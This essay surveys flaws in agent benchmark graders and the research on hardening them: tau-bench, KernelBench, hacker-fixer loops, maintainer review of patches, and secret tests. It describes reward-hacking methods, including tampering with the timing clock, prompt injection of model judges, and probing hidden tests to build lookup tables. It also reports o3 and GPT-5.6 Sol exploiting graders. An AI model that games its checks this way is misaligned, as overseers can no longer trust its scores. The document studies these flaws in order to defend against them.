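*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* includes an automatic reference solver and baseline comparisons in its Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and uses a do-nothing agent to show a flaw in tau-bench's grader. In tau-bench, an agent serves the customers of an airline or a shop and can change their bookings or orders. Some customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the database hasn't changed. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged. It passed 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent built on GPT-4o.

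The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran 14 models on 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, GPT-5 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%. If these were the same tasks, an agent that did nothing would have passed 19 of them, so GPT-5, which passed 15, must have failed at least four of those 19. A score of 30% could therefore come from an agent that handles many real requests but is too willing to bend the rules, or from one that mostly refuses. Reporting results on the forbidden requests separately would distinguish the two.

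It's unclear whether anyone has fixed this problem. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks from the successor, tau2-bench, reports that an agent in tau2-bench must leave the database in the right state and tell the customer every fact the task lists. A silent agent would now fail any refusal task that lists a fact but still pass one that lists none. Nobody seems to have published a tau2-bench score for an agent that does nothing. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes using two models to look for faulty airline tasks, but the models' instructions cover only failed runs, so this search would miss tasks that are too easy to pass.

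The reference solutions are also worth rerunning after release. In OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks broke because the websites changed after the benchmark came out. This lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points. Rerunning the reference solutions monthly would have caught the problem.

The paper that introduced the checklist also uses it to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. For one kind of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in the database's log without checking that the command had run, which inflated scores by 32.5 points. For another, agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a bug, and they found that agents could reach the target by an unintended route.

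### How KernelBench grades speed and correctness

*KernelBench* (2025) asks a model to write kernels, programs that run on a graphics chip, to replace operations in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Its grader has an unusually good oracle, because PyTorch can compute the expected output for any input. The grader runs the new kernel and the PyTorch version on five random inputs and compares the outputs. It then times both and divides PyTorch's time by the kernel's to get the speedup. The benchmark combines the two results in one measure:

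fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel whose speedup is greater than p) / (all tasks)

If a model attempts ten tasks and writes eight correct kernels, three of which run faster than PyTorch, its fast₀ is 80% and its fast₁ is 30%.

Even with such a good oracle, the grader made large errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found that the grader's random inputs varied in value but never in shape or memory layout. The grader therefore passed kernels that would fail on other shapes, and the benchmark overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. The choice of values also matters. ReLU returns 0 for every negative number, so testing it only on negative numbers can't distinguish a working kernel from one that always returns 0.

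The speed measurement had a different flaw. Its clock was an ordinary Python function that the submitted code could alter, so a slow kernel could appear extremely fast.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) applies stricter checks and finds that no model's correct kernels match PyTorch's speed on average at any difficulty level, even when counting only each model's fastest correct kernel from five attempts per task. Gemini 3 Flash produced a correct kernel for 99% of the tasks at the second level, but those kernels ran at 0.65 times PyTorch's speed. A leaderboard based on correctness alone would give it a nearly perfect score, even though the purpose of the task is to make programs faster.

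The clock problem belongs to a wider family. From past incidents, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, derive eight classes of design flaw:

| Class | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution while it works |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs code or data supplied by the agent |
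| Prompt injection | Text in the agent's work can influence a model judge |
| Weak string matching | The grader looks for words that a wrong answer can also contain |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on reports that the agent can alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need, such as administrator rights |

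Better tests help with weak string matching and logic gaps. Most of the other flaws concern what the agent can reach or change, so the benchmark's makers have to redesign the environment to fix them.

### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how many graders a determined agent can beat. They told three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without doing the work. The models saw the task statements but not the graders. A model judge removed the passes that were honest solutions, about a quarter of the total. The models beat the grader on 323 tasks, or 16%. The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and found no mistakes. Because the models were told to cheat, the 16% doesn't show how often agents cheat in normal use.

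Many tasks had several weaknesses, and agents passed one of them in three unrelated ways. The researchers therefore built a loop that attacks the grader again after every repair:

1. **Precheck.** A solver agent attempts the task honestly, up to four times. If it never passes, the loop skips the task.
2. **Attack.** A hacker agent tries to get full marks without doing the task, with up to three attempts. It can read the grader's code.
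3. **Repair.** A fixer agent studies the successful attack and edits the grader to block it. If it decides that the hacker did the work honestly, it changes nothing.
4. **Check.** The solver attempts the task honestly under the edited grader. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the program undoes the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.
5. **Repeat** until the hacker fails three times in a row or the loop has run for ten rounds.

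A repair to grading code applies to every task that uses it. The researchers ran the loop on 100 KernelBench tasks with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, then had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro attack the repaired grader. Because all 100 tasks use the same grader, the researchers measured the outcome on only one task. The known exploits in the table come from 15 published strategies.

| Grader | Known exploits that succeed | Unaided attacks that succeed | Honest kernels accepted |
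|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Final output of the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final output, relaxed afterwards | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The fall from 62% to 0% is the paper's main result, but the grader the loop produced also rejected every honest kernel. To save time, the researchers had used the reference solution in place of a solver agent in step 4. The reference solution never calls the standard PyTorch function for loading custom kernels, so the check didn't detect that the fixer had disabled that function while blocking exploits. After the loop ended, the researchers showed the fixer some honest solutions that had failed and had it relax the grader.

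An attack success rate is meaningful only alongside the acceptance rate for honest kernels, since a grader that fails everything can't be exploited. Before the fifth-round grader was relaxed, only 5% of the known exploits worked, but no honest kernel passed. Afterward, 98% of the honest kernels passed, but so did 41% of the exploits. By the eighth round, the relaxed grader blocked all the attacks and still accepted the honest kernels.

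On 77 varied tasks from Terminal-Bench, with a real solver agent, the improvement was smaller. Exploits that people had found succeeded 39% of the time, down from 50%, and unaided attacks by the stronger model succeeded 17% of the time, down from 39%. The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, debugging a statistical model, the fixer required the program's calculations to match the reference. This stopped hackers from faking a successful result, but it also failed solvers who had added a legitimate refinement to the model.

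Meeting some goals leaves no trace for a grader to check. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the sealed environment, the grader cannot distinguish this from an ordinary deletion.

### Hardening with a weaker model

Benchmark developers can use only today's models, but their grader may have to withstand much better ones next year. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weak model can prepare a grader for stronger attackers. Several of them had also worked on the earlier loop.

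Their own audit found exploits in 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. It found them in 47 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, compared with 13 in the earlier paper. But both papers report exactly 3,632 successful hacks, so the higher share may reflect a different way of counting tasks rather than new attacks.

The new method first moves grading into a separate environment and copies over only the files the task is supposed to produce. The hacker and fixer then take turns as before, but each repair must pass three checks. A reviewer makes sure the repair doesn't change what the task requires, a collection of known honest solutions must still pass, and a solver that hasn't seen any of those solutions must solve the task.

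GPT-5.6 Luna hardened 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and three stronger models attacked them. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded before and after:

| Attacker | Without hints | With published exploits as hints | With the grader's code | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 88.2% → 2.3% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 95.4% → 5.2% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
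| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 23.2% → 1.0% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

The repairs worked well against attackers who couldn't see the grader, and they did little harm to honest work. But when Opus 5 could read the grader's code, 63% of its attacks still succeeded. This matters for public benchmarks because anyone can download their graders, and a future model may have seen them in training.

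All three models successfully attacked the hardened graders less often with hints from published exploits than without hints. The hints described weaknesses that the repairs had already removed, so a developer who tested only known exploits would have overestimated the graders' security.

Repeated attacks also produced better repairs than a single large batch. When the fixer made one repair after seeing up to 15 successful attacks at once, without the three checks, Opus 5's attacks succeeded 72.5% of the time when it had the code, and honest attempts passed only 83% of the time.

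Two details make the results less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol decided which passes counted as hacks, including its own passes, so the table omits any hack it mistook for honest work. Also, across the study's three benchmarks, Opus 5 could no longer beat 201 of the 295 tasks it had originally exploited without hints, but it had only three attempts at each.

### What an unbeaten grader can still accept

BenchJack, the auditing tool built by Wang and colleagues, also repairs the flaws it finds. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, it cut the share of tasks it could exploit from nearly 100% to under 10%. Within three rounds of patching, it could find no more exploits in two of them, WebArena and OSWorld.

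None of the 133 attacks based on known exploits succeeded against the relaxed KernelBench grader. If the attacks were independent, this would put the success rate of similar attacks by the same model below about 2%, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to a better model or a new kind of attack.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, shows that how often tests accept a wrong patch depends heavily on the model trying to exploit them. Rajan had models write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without solving the issue, then ran each passing patch beside the reference solution to confirm that the two behaved differently. With the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. If only differences on inputs that the issue describes are counted, the rates are 8.2% and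 21.8%.

The comparison with the reference solution was essential because, when Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see any of the developers' fix, 31% of the passing "exploits" it wrote were that same fix. For a small bug, the easiest way to pass the tests may be to repair it, though the model could also have remembered the fix.

Repairs to a grader need the same kind of check. Of the model-written tests that ran properly, 61.9% failed on the reference solution. In the version of the repair process that skipped this check, a model judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks were fixed, but running the new tests against the exploits confirmed only one fix. Rajan also attacked the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, on which engineers had spent 404 hours, and still found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

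A grader can also be too loose in ways that attackers overlook. Terminal-Bench-Science grades scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. An agent with an hour per task failed to cheat on any of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then corrupted the reference outputs for 40 tasks by rescaling them, adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing numbers with invalid values. Five of the 40 graders accepted results that were clearly wrong. One gave full marks when every required location was "not a number", because it checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table.

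This method, which Gaia2 also used, needed no language model to make the 780 altered outputs. An attacker looks for an easier way to pass, so it may never try an answer that is wrong by a third, but an honest agent could well submit one by mistake.

### Training on a leaky grader

False acceptances distort benchmark scores, and in training they reward the model for the wrong behaviour. Rajan found such errors in a public set of 5,016 agent runs that SWE-smith's developers had used to train a coding model, keeping only runs that passed the tests. Of 873 patches that Rajan ran beside the reference solution, 169 (19.4%) gave a different result on a case that the issue describes. A model reviewer judged 60 of the 169 (6.9% of all 873) to be real errors and most of the rest harmless. Two reviews by different models are consistent with error rates from 6.4% to 10.5%, and no person checked the reviews.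 One of the rewarded patches loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. Another dropped the security checks from a login service.

Rajan makes no claim about how such patches affect a model. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, fixing the main comparisons and the threshold for a meaningful difference in advance. Zhang trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on 250 short Python problems in two versions of the experiment. The reward came from the original tests, about three per problem, in one version and from a different set of about 105 tests per problem in the other. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated each version five times.

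The weak tests overstated the model's success during training by 8.37 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded solutions that the larger test set rejected and judged 47.6% of them wrong. The rest reflected quirks of the tests. Yet on new problems, the model trained with the stronger tests did only 0.20 points better. With 95% confidence, its advantage was at most 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set as the largest negligible gap.

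This is surprising because false acceptances aren't random. Earlier work had found that training tolerates random errors in up to 15% of verdicts, since they tend to cancel out. But a weak test rewards the same wrong program every time. In arithmetic experiments that Zhang cites, deliberately adding systematic errors of this kind could make training collapse.

The model's mistakes may explain the difference. About the same share of rewarded solutions were wrong at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Training seems to have preserved these errors without teaching the model to look for gaps in the tests. Two other small models also showed no meaningful benefit from the stronger tests.

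Zhang limits the conclusion to models of this size and 400 training steps. The agent that misled Gaia2's judge did learn to exploit its grader, and so did Poolside's coding model when it began taking fixes from the project's history. Those agents could reach a large reward by changing their behaviour, while Zhang's model could only write a short function and would be rewarded for a wrong one only if three tests missed the mistake.

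Before training began, Zhang had the model write 16 solutions to each problem and recorded how often the weak tests passed one that the stronger tests rejected. That rate predicted fairly well on which problems the weak tests would later reward wrong solutions, with a rank correlation of 0.80, so a developer could repair or remove the worst problems before training.

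## Maintainer review: whether a passing fix would be accepted

A project's maintainers may reject a patch that does everything the task statement asks and passes every test. They have to look after the code for years, so they also want it to be readable, documented, tested and consistent with the rest of the project. Bug reports rarely mention these qualities because developers take them for granted. The qualities are still part of the goal if the person who set the task wanted a fix that the project could use.

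### Fifteen submissions, none ready to merge

METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then reviewed one run from each of 15 tasks to judge whether the project could merge the result without substantial extra work. None of the 15 met that standard, including the four that had passed the tests.

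| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests | Submissions that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or poor | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems of code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

In one stdlib task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text between visible characters, so that an emoji made of several parts stays whole. Its code passed all 26 of the developers' test cases, and METR considered it functionally identical to the developers' code. But it was wordier, didn't use a counting function the library already had, and lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix these problems in 15 minutes. The average estimate for the four passing submissions was 26 minutes, a third of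 the time a developer had taken to do the whole task.

The sample is tiny. If maintainers would accept half of all passing submissions, four refusals in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. The reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, they knew that an agent had written the code, and they didn't review any human work the same way. Both projects have unusually high standards. The instructions told the agent to run the project's formatting checks but didn't mention documentation, so a better prompt might have prevented some of the failures.

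### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR (2026) dealt with most of these weaknesses in a second study. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn and one each from pytest and Sphinx, a documentation tool). They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. About nine in ten patches had passed the official tests. The developers' own fixes were also much shorter, averaging about 17 lines compared with more than 500 in the first study.

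For a human baseline, METR added 47 of those fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers knew that some of the patches were written by people, but not which ones. The blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might recognise an old fix or a model's style. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the only problem that all four passing submissions had shared in 2025.

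The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes. Judging from METR's figures, they accepted a little under 40% of the agents' passing patches, averaged over the five models. According to LeadDev, they refused between half and two thirds of these patches, depending on the model.

Maintainers rejected more than 60% of the agents' passing fixes, but they also rejected 32% of the human fixes that their own projects had merged. METR therefore uses the human fixes as a baseline and divides every acceptance rate by 0.68. This is the correction for a noisy grader, c = (p − a)/(1 − r − a), with the maintainer as the grader. It assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good fixes (r = 0.32) and accept no bad ones (a = 0). The correction raises an acceptance rate of 38% to 56%, from which METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

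The corrected acceptance rate is less certain than the raw one. With only 47 human fixes, the true baseline could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected rate between 47% and 69%. The correction also assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should have refused. If they accept 10% of such patches, the corrected rate falls to 48%.

METR assumed maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a side check on 27 tasks, maintainers found only one where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI's audit found flawed tests in at least 16% of Verified, but the two results are compatible because a sample of 27 is too small to rule out a rate of up to about 19%.

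### Which refusals a better test would prevent

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Tests can in principle catch the first two. A wrong fix fails on some input, and Wang and colleagues found that the projects' other test files catch some of the cases where a patch breaks other code.

A case from Django shows how a reviewer's objection can point to an ordinary bug. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an issue about duplicate results from a database query. A developer added `distinct()` to the query, and the project accepted the change because it passed the tests. Other developers later reversed it because it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL. The issue then stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three designs and chose a different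 one. When the researchers gave the issue to an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, it also used `distinct()` and passed the SWE-bench tests. A test that ran the query on PostgreSQL should have caught the bug.

Complaints about quality are harder to turn into tests, but other automatic checks can catch some of them. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries several such checks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the criteria for its 150 tasks and marked some as "blockers", which a patch must meet to score above zero.

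| Reason for refusal | What could catch it automatically |
|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour | A test of the case the patch gets wrong |
| Broken code elsewhere | The project's other tests |
| Formatting and type errors | The project's own checking tools |
| Missing or empty tests | Running the agent's tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail |
| Unnecessary changes | Limits on which files and how many lines may change |
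| Missing documentation | A program can check that it exists, but not that it is any good |
| Wordy, repetitive or fragile code | Only a model judge |

One FrontierCode task belongs in the last row. It requires a single function through which a program prints all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's current output can distinguish this version from one that uses the function for every line. But if a developer later changed where warnings go, only the first line would go to the new destination, and the maintainer made this a blocker.

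Opus 4.8 had the best scores at launch, 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition has since revised the benchmark, and its leaderboard now shows version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The launch scores measure agreement with criteria that maintainers wrote in advance. Unlike METR, Cognition doesn't report having maintainers review the agents' patches blind, so it isn't clear how closely a FrontierCode pass matches a real decision to merge.

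### SWE-Gate: review comments as tests

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns reviewers' demands, taken from comments in merged pull requests, into ordinary tests, with no judge involved. In one pull request, a contributor to Pydantic, a data-validation library, added a feature by changing a public format. The reviewer pointed out that this would break other people's code and suggested a new parameter instead. One test can check that the feature works, and another that code written for the old format still runs.

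A language model extracts such demands, and filters discard those about formatting, naming or documentation and those too vague to test. An agent then finds a place in a different project where the same demand would make sense, plants a bug there, and writes functional tests to check the repair and constraint tests to check the reviewer's demand. The agent also writes one repair that passes only the functional tests, which proves that a patch can fix the bug and still break the constraint, and another that passes both sets, which proves that the task is possible. People inspected each of the 303 remaining tasks.

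In one task, a program must raise an error when someone tries to save a data type that the file format doesn't support. The constraint is that the error message must name the type. He and colleagues ran four models on all the tasks twice, once with the constraint in the instructions and once without.

| Model | Passed functional tests | Also met the constraint | Share of passes that broke it | The same, with the constraint withheld |
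|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.9% | 52.8% | 29.5% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.7% | 42.9% | 35.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 39.6% | 35.8% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 4.3% | 53.6% | 79.2% |

When the instructions included the constraint, 221 of the 644 passing repairs (34.3%) violated it. These are clear false acceptances by the functional tests, because the agents had been told to follow the constraint. The last column is more ambiguous. A competent developer might well name the type in an error message without being asked, but some constraints are choices that nobody could infer from the bug report. Failing an agent for missing one of those repeats the mistake of requiring `get_annotation` in pylint.

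He and colleagues kept only tasks where at least one plausible repair would violate the constraint, so the 34.3% doesn't estimate how often agents' patches break such rules in real projects. They report no results for human developers. The study shows that part of what METR's maintainers would call quality can be written down and tested. The stronger models had the most trouble with constraints that required a fix to cover related cases as well as the reported one, and with constraints about releasing resources such as open files.

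### Disagreement, mistakes and second chances

Only one maintainer reviewed each patch in METR's second study, so the results don't show how often two maintainers would disagree. The closest thing to a measure of disagreement is the 32% of human fixes that a maintainer in the study refused even though a colleague had previously merged them. Most of those refusals were close decisions, and on average the maintainers rated the human fixes 90% of the way to being mergeable.

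METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, but the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores. Objections to final details therefore can't explain most of the gap between the agents' test scores and the maintainers' reviews.

Maintainers also accept poor work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which agents claimed to have made a program faster. Only 18 delivered the gain, and nine brought no significant improvement or made things worse. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a code-checking tool on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and concluded that merging is not a reliable sign of quality. The acceptance rate also depends on the setting. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull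 Requests* (2026), real projects merged 73.5% of the agent-written refactorings studied, which reorganise code without changing what it does. That is nearly twice the rate in METR's study, though the work differs and developers may have revised those pull requests before merging.

The agents in METR's studies submitted once, with no chance to revise after review. Most human contributors revise their work after a reviewer comments, and the 47 human fixes were the final versions from that process, so METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code.

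SWE-Gate gives some idea of how much feedback might help. Telling GPT-5.5 about the constraint raised the share of its passing repairs that complied from 54.6% to 70.5%. But telling the other three models made them fail the functional tests more often, by 3.3 to 9.9 points, so GPT-5.4-mini's overall success rose by only 3.3 points. Yu, Wang and colleagues found a smaller effect in a similar experiment, which used a model judge and design rules taken from past reviews. Showing agents the relevant rules cut violations by at most 6.35 points, and more than 30% remained. Both experiments gave advice before the work began, but a comment on a specific line of a finished patch is easier to act on. METR's estimate of 26 minutes per repair suggests that many refusals need only one more round of revision.

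### Do comparisons between models survive?

Those who defend test-based scores can accept that maintainers would reject some passing patches. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) calls passing the tests "a necessary first step, but not a complete basis" for judging a patch. If maintainers would reject about the same proportion of every model's passing patches, the scores are too high but still rank the models correctly. Critics reply that the proportion differs between models and will grow as developers train models to pass tests, because such training doesn't reward readable code.

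Unequal refusal rates can reverse a ranking of models, just as unequal false acceptance rates can. At the two ends of the range LeadDev reports, a model that passes 60% of tasks and has half of those passes accepted ends up with 30% of tasks accepted, while a model that passes 75% and has a third of those accepted ends up with 25%.

SWE-Gate's results support the defenders. The four models tested rank in the same order with and without the constraint tests, and the gap between the two scores is almost constant for the top three, at 22 to 24 points. The strongest model also had the smallest share of passing fixes that broke the constraint.

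METR's maintainers give the critics a better case. They found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. METR also converted both sets of verdicts into 50% time horizons, the measure it later tried to estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
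| Claude 4 Opus | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 ranks second by tests but ties for last by maintainer review, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranks first on both. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, so the exact order below first place means little. Still, GPT-5's drop fits what the maintainers wrote about its code. Yu, Wang and colleagues also found almost no statistical connection between whether a patch passed the tests and whether it followed the project's design rules, which suggests that a higher pass rate doesn't come with better design.

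The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. METR found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainer acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5, so the true difference could be zero. The estimate falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that led the field at release are included. The gap narrowed in scikit-learn.

The gap between the test pass rate and the maintainer acceptance rate could widen even if newer models' passing patches were no less acceptable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63. If maintainers accepted the same share of each model's passing patches, the gap in points would roughly double because there would be more passing patches to reject. Over the five models, this effect alone would widen the gap by about 12 points a year, which is more than METR measured.

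Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data, that models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. It compares three ways of predicting each model's acceptance rate from the others' rates. A flat line does best, with a squared error of 0.0100, against 0.0129 for a steady rise. Five noisy points can't support the conclusion, because a flat line often predicts best in a small sample even when there is a real trend.

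None of these studies compares the same model before and after training on test results, so they can't show whether such training causes the differences between models. The newest model whose patches METR's maintainers reviewed dates from September 2025. For later models, a large lead in pass rate probably still means more usable patches, but a lead of a few points between models from different developers could easily disappear once maintainers review the patches.

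## What can be checked when tests or tasks are secret

Nearly all the checks described so far require running the tests, reading the reference solution or following what the agent did. Many benchmarks keep some of this material secret, either from the agent or from everyone outside the organisation that runs them.

### Hidden from the agent, or hidden from outsiders

SWE-bench publishes its tests, so anyone can audit them, but it doesn't give them to the agent. An agent that can read the tests can write code that satisfies only those tests. A benchmark can prevent this and still publish its tests, as long as the agent can't look them up while it works.

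Other benchmarks hide whole tasks from outsiders, including the statements and solutions, mainly to avoid contamination, since anything on the public web can end up in a model's training data. Scale AI also can't legally release the private code it bought from startups for part of SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems lists unsolved mathematical questions publicly, but Epoch charges for the programs that check proposed solutions. The fees help pay for new problems, because each solution effectively uses one up.

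Hiding a task from the public doesn't always hide it from AI developers. Evaluators often run a model on its developer's servers, which then receive the task statement and every file the agent opens. The hidden tests can stay on the evaluator's machine. A contract can forbid the developer from training on what it receives, but outsiders can't confirm that the developer complies.

### What each check needs

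| Method | What the checker needs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The tests and the code they run | Code that no test reaches |
| Mutation testing | Tests that can be run, and a reference solution | Wrong work that passes |
| Specification checking | The task statement and the tests | Untested requirements and unstated demands |
| Witness tests | The statement, the reference solution and a submission | An error in that submission |
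| Exploitation audit | Records of the agent's runs | Copied answers and tampering |
| Known-wrong submissions | Permission to submit work and see the verdicts | A limit on false acceptance |

OpenAI needed almost all of this for its audit of SWE-bench Pro.

Without the reference solution, a checker can't do mutation testing, which needs a correct program to alter, or confirm a new test's expected result by running the solution. Without the tests, a checker can still find wrong work that passed by comparing submissions with the task statement, but can't find out which test requirement made a correct submission fail. Records of the runs are enough to catch an agent downloading the developers' fix, but they usually contain the task statement, so an owner who hides the tasks has to hide the records too.

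Unlike most checks, mutation testing requires running the tests but not reading them. An outsider could therefore send mutants to the tests' owner, who would grade them privately and send back the results.

### What a score shows on its own

An outsider who has only a published score can't work out how much of the agent's work was right. The pass-rate formula, p = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a, has one known quantity and three unknown ones. A score of 64% fits all of these:

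| Work that is right (c) | Wrong work accepted (a) | Right work rejected (r) | Score (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| 52% | 25% | 0% | 64% |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 64% |

A score of 64% is consistent with any value of c, the share of tasks the agent got right. An agent that got everything wrong would score 64% if the grader accepted 64% of its wrong work (a = 0.64), and a flawless agent would score 64% if the grader rejected 36% of its right work (r = 0.36). Scoring more agents doesn't help, because each has its own unknown c and probably its own a and r.

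Limits on the error rates narrow the possible range of c. If a is at most 25% and r is at most 20%, c must be between 52% and 80%. The owner of a secret benchmark could therefore tell readers a good deal by publishing only these two limits.

An outsider with permission to submit work can estimate an upper limit on the grader's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong work it accepts. Suppose they submit 100 pieces of work known to be wrong, each for a randomly chosen task, and the grader rejects them all. If the true false acceptance rate were a, this would happen with probability (1 − a)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when a is 2.95%. The outsider can therefore say with 95% confidence that a is below about 3%. In general, n rejections out of n give an upper limit of about 3/n.

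If the grader also accepts 100 submissions known to be right, the same reasoning limits r to 3%. With both limits, a score of 64% means c is between 63% and 66%. The 100 submissions would need to include solutions that differ from the reference, or the check would miss the kind of unfairness that OpenAI found.

The limit on a covers only the kind of wrong work the outsider submitted. Nearly all of a hundred empty patches would fail, but that would show very little about how the tests treat patches that are almost right. In the SWE-ABS regrading of SWE-bench Verified, the same tests had accepted about 3% of Llama 4 Scout's wrong work and 39% of Claude 4.5 Opus's. An outsider who can't read the task statements will find it hard to produce wrong work that resembles a strong agent's.

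### How verdicts leak the tests

Each verdict also reveals something about the tests. For example, suppose the program that decides whether a customer is an adult has secret tests at ages 10, 18 and 30. Someone with a correct program can submit a copy changed to give the wrong answer for every age from 0 to 63. If it is rejected, at least one of those ages is tested. By halving the range each time, they can find one tested age between 0 and 127 in seven submissions, and all three in a little over twenty. They can then pass with a lookup table that contains only those three ages and their answers.

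This is mutation testing done from outside, so an honest auditor learns the same secrets as an attacker. The owner can limit what either learns by grading submissions in batches and reporting only how many passed. For 100 submissions, separate verdicts can reveal up to 100 bits of information, while a single total reveals less than 7. An auditor needs only the total for the 3% limit. The owner can also cap the number of batches, but this limits how precisely anyone can measure the error rates.

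Agents can do this probing too, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

### Whether a hidden grader deters exploitation

In 2025, METR looked for reward hacking by OpenAI's model o3 on two sets of tasks. Luo and colleagues cite METR's finding that o3 exploited the grading in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, where the agent could see the scoring function, and in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST. They mention the visible scoring function as one possible contributor to the difference.

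The two sets differ in other ways that could matter as much. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems in which the agent tries to improve a score as much as possible. *Think Fast* (2026) describes HCAST as covering software engineering, cybersecurity and general reasoning as well as machine learning, with most tasks graded pass or fail. An agent has little reason to cheat on a short task it can finish honestly, whereas an open-ended score nearly always leaves room for improvement. The figures also come from a single model.

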